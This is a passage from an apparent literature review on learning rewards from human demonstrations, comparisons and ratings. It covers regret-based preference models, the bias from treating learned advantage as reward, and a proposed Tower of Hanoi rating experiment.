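In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) convert feedback into rankings. Good demonstrations rank above the program's own attempts, and failed demonstrations rank below them. This avoids summing over every trajectory the demonstrator could have chosen. With comparisons and good demonstrations, the method beat two existing ones in all four test environments. It did best with good demonstrations alone in two environments, with comparisons and good demonstrations in a third, and with the full mixture of feedback in the fourth.

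Having participants mark their failed demonstrations could be useful for the reward maps of Gupta and colleagues, in which failed attempts added reward to the wrong triangle. The marked trajectories would instead count as evidence against reward at that triangle.

The best type of feedback to request depends on how much the analyst can collect. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative when the program had little information about the reward, and comparisons became better later. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. Demonstrations ruled out the most rewards when there were only five pieces of feedback, because an optimal trajectory beats every alternative from the same start. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more, because they can also rank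 two bad trajectories, or two with different starts.

Larian and colleagues also prove that one environment can leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited feedback of every type, if another environment offers contrasts that the first lacks. In the example of the fork, no film can show the lake if no path leads there. Their teaching program picks the environments first and then the feedback within them. On grids it had not used for teaching, the resulting rewards led to perfect or nearly perfect behaviour, while feedback from randomly chosen environments did worse. However, the simulated teacher uses the true reward to choose what to show, which an analyst trying to discover a person's reward cannot do.

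### Evidence from people

Baur et al., Metz et al. and Brown et al. all used simulated raters to generate feedback. These raters had access to the true reward, and their errors mostly followed the formula that the learning program assumed. Metz et al. encourage experiments to measure how people's errors differ.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) tested a method that learns from ratings. Eight people rated two simulated robots, and programs trained on their ratings did slightly worse than programs trained on simulated ratings. The human raters often gave different scores to trajectories with similar returns, which a simulated rater would rarely do. The results show that learning from human ratings is feasible, but the study had only eight raters and the method used no demonstrations. None of the studies discussed here combines demonstrations and ratings from the same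 people, so it is unknown whether the gains from combining them hold outside simulations.

It is also unclear whether people rate a stretch of behaviour by the total reward it collects, as *MAVRL* assumes. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in which this seems wrong. One car speeds towards a wall but has not hit it yet. Another scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The first has lost nothing, so its total is higher, but most people would probably prefer the second.

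Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret*, the value lost by not making the best moves:

$$\text{regret}(\xi)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

A* is a move's advantage relative to the best policy, so it is 0 for a best move and negative for any other. In a grid task, regret predicted people's choices between pairs of trajectories better than total reward did. That experiment used comparisons, but ratings may well work the same way, since the people who trained MacGlashan's virtual dogs also judged steps against a standard. Simulated ratings based on total reward could not reveal a mismatch between total reward and how people actually rate.

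### Mistaking advantage for reward

Suppose a solver's true reward is −1 for every move until the target. The best achievable value of a state is then minus its distance from the target. A move towards the target has an advantage of 0, a sideways move −1 and a move away −2. If a rater judges moves by advantage and the analyst treats the ratings as rewards, the final move onto the target gets the same inferred reward as any other move towards it, so the inferred reward no longer shows that reaching the target was the solver's only goal.

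A program that plans with these rewards still solves the puzzle. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that using the exact advantage as the reward preserves the best policies, because it equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. It also makes learning faster, since the best move always has the highest immediate reward. This may explain why programs that wrongly assume total reward often perform well.

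The error does more harm when the goal is to describe what people value, especially if the analyst allows only per-state rewards. For a target in T2, the two moves from other T1 states into the gateway 1110 both lead forward, so raters would praise almost every arrival there. People also reach 0110, one move earlier, by moving sideways or back. The gateway would therefore seem more rewarding than 0110, even if people cared only about the target. Demonstrations by efficient solvers would only partly correct this, because a moderate reward at the gateway also fits their routes.

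Planning can also fail, because feedback does not determine the overall level of the advantages. Adding a constant c to every move's advantage does not change comparisons between stretches of equal length, and with ratings, the cut-points can shift to offset it. In the puzzle, a loop of n moves then earns n(c − 1). If c is 1.5, stepping forward and back earns 1, so the program keeps looping and never finishes. If c is below 1, every loop loses reward and the program finishes.

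Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, comparing programs that treated the learned advantage as a reward with programs that simply chose the move with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. To reduce the bias, they included comparisons in which an attempt has ended and the agent stays in the final state for a reward of 0. This brought the highest learned advantage in each state closer to its correct value of 0, but did not remove the bias completely.

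Another remedy is to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried to make people's judgements match either total reward or regret. Showing participants the total reward or regret worked, but this requires already knowing the reward. Training participants also worked, although the effect did not carry over to a new task in a follow-up experiment, possibly because the training was tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had a clear effect in some cases.

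The Tower of Hanoi offers a simpler solution. According to Knox and colleagues' 2022 analysis, total reward and regret lead to the same preferences when moves are deterministic and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Every attempt at the puzzle starts at 0000, so for a given target the two quantities differ only by a constant and a change of sign. An experimenter could therefore ask participants to rate whole attempts instead of single moves. If participants consistently preferred one of two equally long solutions, their preference would have to come from the states along the way. Such a preference would be better evidence that people value a gateway for itself than how often they pass through it.
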